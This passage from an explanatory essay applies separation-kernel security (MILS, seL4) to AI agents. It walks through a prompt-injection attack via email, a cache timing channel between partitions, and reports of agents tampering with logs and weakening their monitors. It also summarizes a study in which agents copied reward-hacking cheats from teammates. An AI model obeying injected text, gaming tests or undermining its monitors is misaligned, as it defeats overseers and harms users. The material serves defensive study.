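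In the undivided design, one model has all the mail tools and reads the stranger's email in the same context as the user's request. If it follows the stranger's instructions, it uses its permitted tools to find the password-reset message and forward it. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail lets the message through.

A divided design could have seven partitions:

- The planner is a model that turns the user's request into a program.
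- The interpreter is conventional software that runs the program.
- The mailbox reader can fetch mail but cannot send it.
- The summarizer is a quarantined model with no tools.
- The guard is conventional software that checks outgoing messages.
- The mail sender is the only component with permission to send.
- The monitor keeps records and can stop the mail sender.

The permitted channels are as follows, and the design allows no others.

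| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| User | Planner | The request, including Dana's address |
| Planner | Interpreter | The program |
| Interpreter | Mailbox reader | Search words and dates |
| Interpreter | Summarizer | The instruction to summarize |
| Mailbox reader | Summarizer | Matching emails |
| Summarizer | Guard | The text of the summary |
| Interpreter | Guard | Dana's address |
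| Guard | Mail sender | The approved message |
| Guard | User | Notice that the message passed or failed the check |
| Interpreter and guard | Monitor | Copies of programs, messages and decisions |
| Monitor | Mail sender | "Stop" |

The same malicious email now takes a different path:

1. The planner writes its program from the user's request alone: find this week's emails about Project A, summarize them and send the result to Dana.
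2. The mailbox reader fetches the matching emails, including the stranger's. The password-reset message doesn't match, so it stays in the mailbox.
3. The summarizer reads the stranger's instructions and may try to follow them. It has no way to search the mailbox or send mail, so it can only change the text of the summary.
4. The guard takes the address from the interpreter and the text from the summarizer. It rejects text in the wrong format and removes non-printing characters, which attackers can use to hide data.
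5. The mail sender sends the summary to Dana, and nothing goes to the stranger.

The summary may still be false or contain a harmful request to Dana, because the design lets text reach her. But the stranger cannot get the password-reset message or choose where the mail goes.

The guard sits between the summarizer and the mail sender because text influenced by strangers would leave the system there. No arrow runs from the mailbox reader or the summarizer back to the planner. Adding one would usefully let the assistant revise its plan after reading the mail, but a stranger could then change the plan by sending an email.

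Bob's reminder would need another channel because his address comes from an email. The guard would have to compare that address with the user's contacts or ask the user for approval. Willison worries that people who are asked for approval too often will approve everything, as most users of the SIGMA message system did decades earlier.

In the second MILS step, the designer assigns these components to hardware. Willison notes that a small quarantined model could run on the user's computer, so the company hosting the planner would never receive the mail. If both models run on one server, the software that keeps their contexts apart becomes part of the trusted computing base. The guard, mailbox reader and mail sender are simple enough to run in partitions on a separation kernel.

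### A partition for the monitor

The monitor needs its own partition because an agent that can change its monitor can escape it. In 1972, the Anderson panel required any mechanism that checks access to be "tamper proof" and to "always be invoked", as Boettcher and colleagues quote it. Pirch and colleagues tampered with log files on three of their four agents. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under.

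In the inbox design, the planner and summarizer have no channel to the monitor, so neither model can edit the monitor's records, change its rules or switch it off. The monitor gets its information from the interpreter and the guard rather than from a model's account of its own actions. Every outgoing message has to pass through the guard, so the assistant cannot send one without it being recorded.

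The channel out of the monitor should be narrow too. If the monitor is itself a language model, the messages it inspects may contain a prompt injection aimed at it. If the monitor's only command is "stop", a successful attack could interrupt the user's mail or make the monitor miss something, but could not use the monitor to send a message.

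## How far do the guarantees reach in an AI system?

The strongest guarantee so far that a kernel's code obeys its security policy comes from seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs). The 2013 paper *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, gives a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C can keep partitions apart and let information pass only along permitted channels.

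### What the seL4 proof covers

The proof assumes that the programs in the partitions are all malicious, work together, and know the kernel's code and configuration. They may run any instructions and make any request of the kernel. These assumptions cover a language model that a stranger controls through prompt injection, so the limits on where information can go also apply to AI, however the model behaves.

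The argument has three parts:

1. The C code never does anything that a simpler, abstract description of the kernel rules out. If C is the code, A the description, s a starting state and e a sequence of events, then outcomes(C, s, e) ⊆ outcomes(A, s, e). This part alone took about 25 person-years.
2. A partition can change only what its permissions cover.
3. What a partition can observe depends only on information that it has permission to read.

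Researchers proved the two security properties for the abstract description, and the link between description and code extends them to the C code. This extension could fail if the description left open a choice whose result a partition could see. For example, if the description let the kernel return either 0 or 1, code that returned 1 exactly when another partition's secret bit was 1 would fit the description and leak the bit. Murray and colleagues therefore removed every such choice, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

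The work exposed channels that surprised people who had used seL4 for years. A program refers to each kernel object through a capability, a token that combines a reference with permissions, and the kernel deletes an object when no capability to it remains. A partition could therefore find out whether another partition still held a capability to the same object by giving up its own. The remedy was to keep a spare copy of the capability that no partition can delete.

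Murray and colleagues also list their assumptions. The compiler, 450 lines of assembly code, the hardware and the boot code must all work correctly. Direct memory access must be off, as it was on Rushby's SUE. Only the timer may send interrupts, so programs must keep checking other devices for input. Whoever sets up the system must configure the permitted channels correctly.

Later work has removed some of these assumptions. Heiser (2026) reports that a separate tool now proves that the machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The company Proofcraft says it has extended the confidentiality proof to 64-bit Arm processors (*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*). But *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) still lists the start-up code as unverified and the proof for multicore processors as unfinished. Large language models usually run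 on graphics processors that rely on direct memory access, so the proved configuration suits an agent's conventional parts, such as a guard, better than the model itself.

### Leaks through time

The mathematics behind the 2013 proof does not represent time explicitly, so the proof does not cover fine-grained timing. Murray and colleagues knew that seL4 had timing channels. For example, a partition could overrun its turn by making a request just before the turn ended, and the next partition could notice the delay.

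Shared caches cause a harder problem. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk from September 2026, Sison illustrates how a Trojan can signal to a spy in another partition:

1. The spy reads some of its own data, which the processor copies into the cache.
2. To send a 1, the Trojan reads enough of its own data to push the spy's out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The spy reads its data again and times the read. A slow read means 1 and a fast one means 0.

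Neither program touches the other's memory, and each partition's registers and memory hold exactly what they would on a private machine. Only the speed differs, and Rushby's definition of separation does not cover speed.

A kernel has two defences. It can give each partition its own section of the cache, which works for the larger caches outside the processor core. It can also clear all the state inside the core at each switch and then wait until a fixed time. Clearing takes longer when the last program has changed more data, so without the wait, the next program could infer from the delay how much had changed.

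Clearing is difficult on fast processors. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) found this in *fence.t.s* with the OpenC910, a commercial design that executes instructions out of order. The OpenC910 keeps a table of where it has stored each register's value. The table affects speed and can therefore leak information, but wiping it would lose the values. Their procedure saves the registers to memory. It then clears the caches, the circuits that predict a program's next steps and the core's other internal state, restores the registers and waits. This required adding one instruction to the processor.

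Wistoff and colleagues tested the procedure by having a Trojan and a spy try to communicate through the data cache, the instruction cache and a prediction table. All three leaked without the procedure, but with it the measured leakage was no more than noise would produce. The procedure slowed programs by 1.0% on average. The machine ran an experimental version of seL4, which separately divided the larger L2 cache between partitions.

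A proof that seL4 prevents timing channels remained unfinished in September 2026, even for partitions with no permitted channels between them. Sison's team first tried to record every memory address that the kernel touched, but this broke the existing proofs in more than 685 places. The team now aims to show that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. If two partitions are permitted to share memory for one-way messages, the receiver can also signal back to the sender by reading, because its reads affect how quickly the sender can reach the same memory. Copying each message between separate buffers prevents this but is slow.

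The proof will also need suitable hardware. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the Intel-type and Arm processors his group examined had no way to clear much of their internal state. Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind this work, concludes in *Time Protection* that complete protection is impossible on current hardware.

With an AI agent, the main danger is the code it writes and runs, because that code can time its own memory accesses. Spying this way would be much harder for a quarantined model that has no tools and produces only text.

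### Harmful messages on permitted channels

A kernel with no timing channels would still deliver every message its configuration allows, including the false summary that could reach Dana in the inbox example. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that a prompt injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule an ordinary operating system enforces.

Content can be harmful without containing an instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade tricks such as writing code to return the wrong answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task, but agents in teams could read a record of the code their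 teammates had submitted.

The table gives results from several of Vaid's experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

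Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheating agent in each. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

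Part of the rise may have had another cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents who had seen no cheating still cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. The effect in the networks also didn't last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

A separation kernel would have permitted everything that happened here, because the agents were supposed to read one another's code. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but it was not a guard in Rushby's sense, because it labelled messages without stopping them. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats would stop the cheating from spreading. The automatic check did more harm than the reviewer, because it accepted any code that passed the faulty test and agents took its approval as permission.

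Separating contexts reduced repeated cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%.

### Inside a single model

A kernel protects a secret by controlling access to the memory that holds it. A fact or a goal inside a language model has no separate place in memory. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and each fact or tendency depends on many weights that also serve other purposes. Nobody knows how to write one of Rushby's abstraction functions for "what the model knows about salaries" or "the model's tendency to please its user".

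Text also mixes inside the model, because each word it writes can draw on everything earlier in its context. An email may therefore influence everything the model writes after it. CaMeL avoids this by giving the email to a separate model, so the isolation boundary is around that model rather than inside it.

Two model calls can safely share the same weights if neither can change them, just as two partitions can run the same program. But both calls can then draw on whatever the model learned in training. If a company trains a model on confidential mail, every partition that runs the model may be able to reproduce some of that mail, however carefully the designer has limited the channels between partitions. The calls also share the model's weaknesses, so an injection that works on one is likely to work on the other.

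Researchers can sometimes detect roughly what a model has taken from its context. Vaid trained a probe, a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity, to recognize when Llama-3.1-8B had permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw an accepted cheat averaged 0.49. Those that saw the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35, and the margins of error overlapped. Such a score might help with monitoring, but a partition boundary has to hold in every state, and an average cannot show that it does.

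### Classifiers in the trusted computing base

A kernel cannot judge content, so designers add components that try to. Zou and colleagues propose AgentKernel, which puts a security layer between an agent and its models, tools and stored data. Fixed rules handle the clear cases. One language-model classifier checks the agent's incoming text for manipulation, and another checks whether an ambiguous or high-impact action fits the user's goal.

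Zou and colleagues treat the agent and its own model as untrusted, but they are inconsistent about the classifiers. Their formal list of the trusted computing base omits the classifiers, although their discussion of limitations includes them because their decisions affect what the agent reads and does. The classifiers do belong in the trusted computing base, and this weakens the assurance considerably. The seL4 team could check code against an exact description of what the kernel should do, but no such description exists for "manipulative text", so there is nothing to prove the classifier against. Tests can estimate its error rate on a sample, but an attacker who understands the classifier can write text that it misses.

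Other parts of the design limit the damage. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel gives the operating system a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use. The list also applies to any program the tool starts. A deceived classifier might approve a harmful message to a permitted address, but the tool should still be unable to reach a forbidden one. Zou and colleagues have not yet verified these properties by machine or tested the whole design under realistic attack.

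A designer can protect the fixed rules from the classifier's mistakes by allowing the classifier only to block actions. If every action must first satisfy the rules, a fooled classifier may fail to stop a harmful action, but it cannot authorize one that the rules forbid. The guarantee about destinations then doesn't depend on the classifier, although any claim about content still does.

### Rushby's own position

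Rushby applied his approach to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), written with Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot show that serious failures are as rare as they need to be, for example once in a million uses. Engineers also need to understand how a component works, which they consider infeasible for trained networks. They therefore propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that check its behaviour.

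In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and conclude that "we should stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI". They want policymakers to encourage or require partitioning, outside monitoring, diverse components and fail-safe mechanisms, especially in high-risk uses.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that guards often need AI themselves. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognize other vehicles, and they expect that checking a language model's work will usually involve more AI. In their 2024 report, "Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective", they propose layers of protection in which simpler or different systems guard the AI guard and the last layer is conventional software.

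A final check by conventional software suits a car better than an email assistant. Given the positions of the other vehicles, the software can calculate whether the car has room to stop. For an email, it can check the address and format but not whether a summary is honest. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify or check for general-purpose agents. For such agents, the final check can guarantee where a message goes but not that its content is harmless.

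### The case for making the model safe

If no outside check can recognize a dishonest summary, the user depends on the model not to write one. This is the best argument for working on the model itself. An AI guard must also behave reliably, so building good guards requires some of the same work as building good models.

Vaid's study offers evidence for this view, though it was not a reply to Bloomfield and Rushby. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in the record. In a similar experiment, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated after seeing one accepted cheat. The channel and the rules did not explain the difference, and Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain it.

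But the result falls far short of the assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby want. Even if the trials were independent, 84 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. The ranking may also change with the setting. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

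The two sides disagree less than the call to stop aligning models suggests. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby write that both approaches have merit and that designers can combine them. The two sides still disagree about how much a safety case may rely on the model's good behaviour. Vaid's results justify using a better model to reduce failures, but they don't justify removing the guards.

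Bloomfield and Rushby also base their priorities on a forecast that the threats from artificial general intelligence (AGI) are remote, because they consider current technology "a long way" from real intelligence. They want policymakers to concentrate on systems only a little more powerful than those of 2025. Their 2025 paper gives no measurements to support the forecast. If capabilities grow faster than they expect, policymakers who follow this advice will have prepared for the wrong systems.

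The seL4 proof does not depend on the forecast, since it already allows for hostile programs that try anything. The forecast matters more for guards that judge content. A model that can work longer without help gives them more to check, and a more capable model may be better at hiding harm in work that looks acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby say that existential threats, even improbable ones, would require "massive assurance", which a guard cannot provide if it cannot reliably recognize harmful content.
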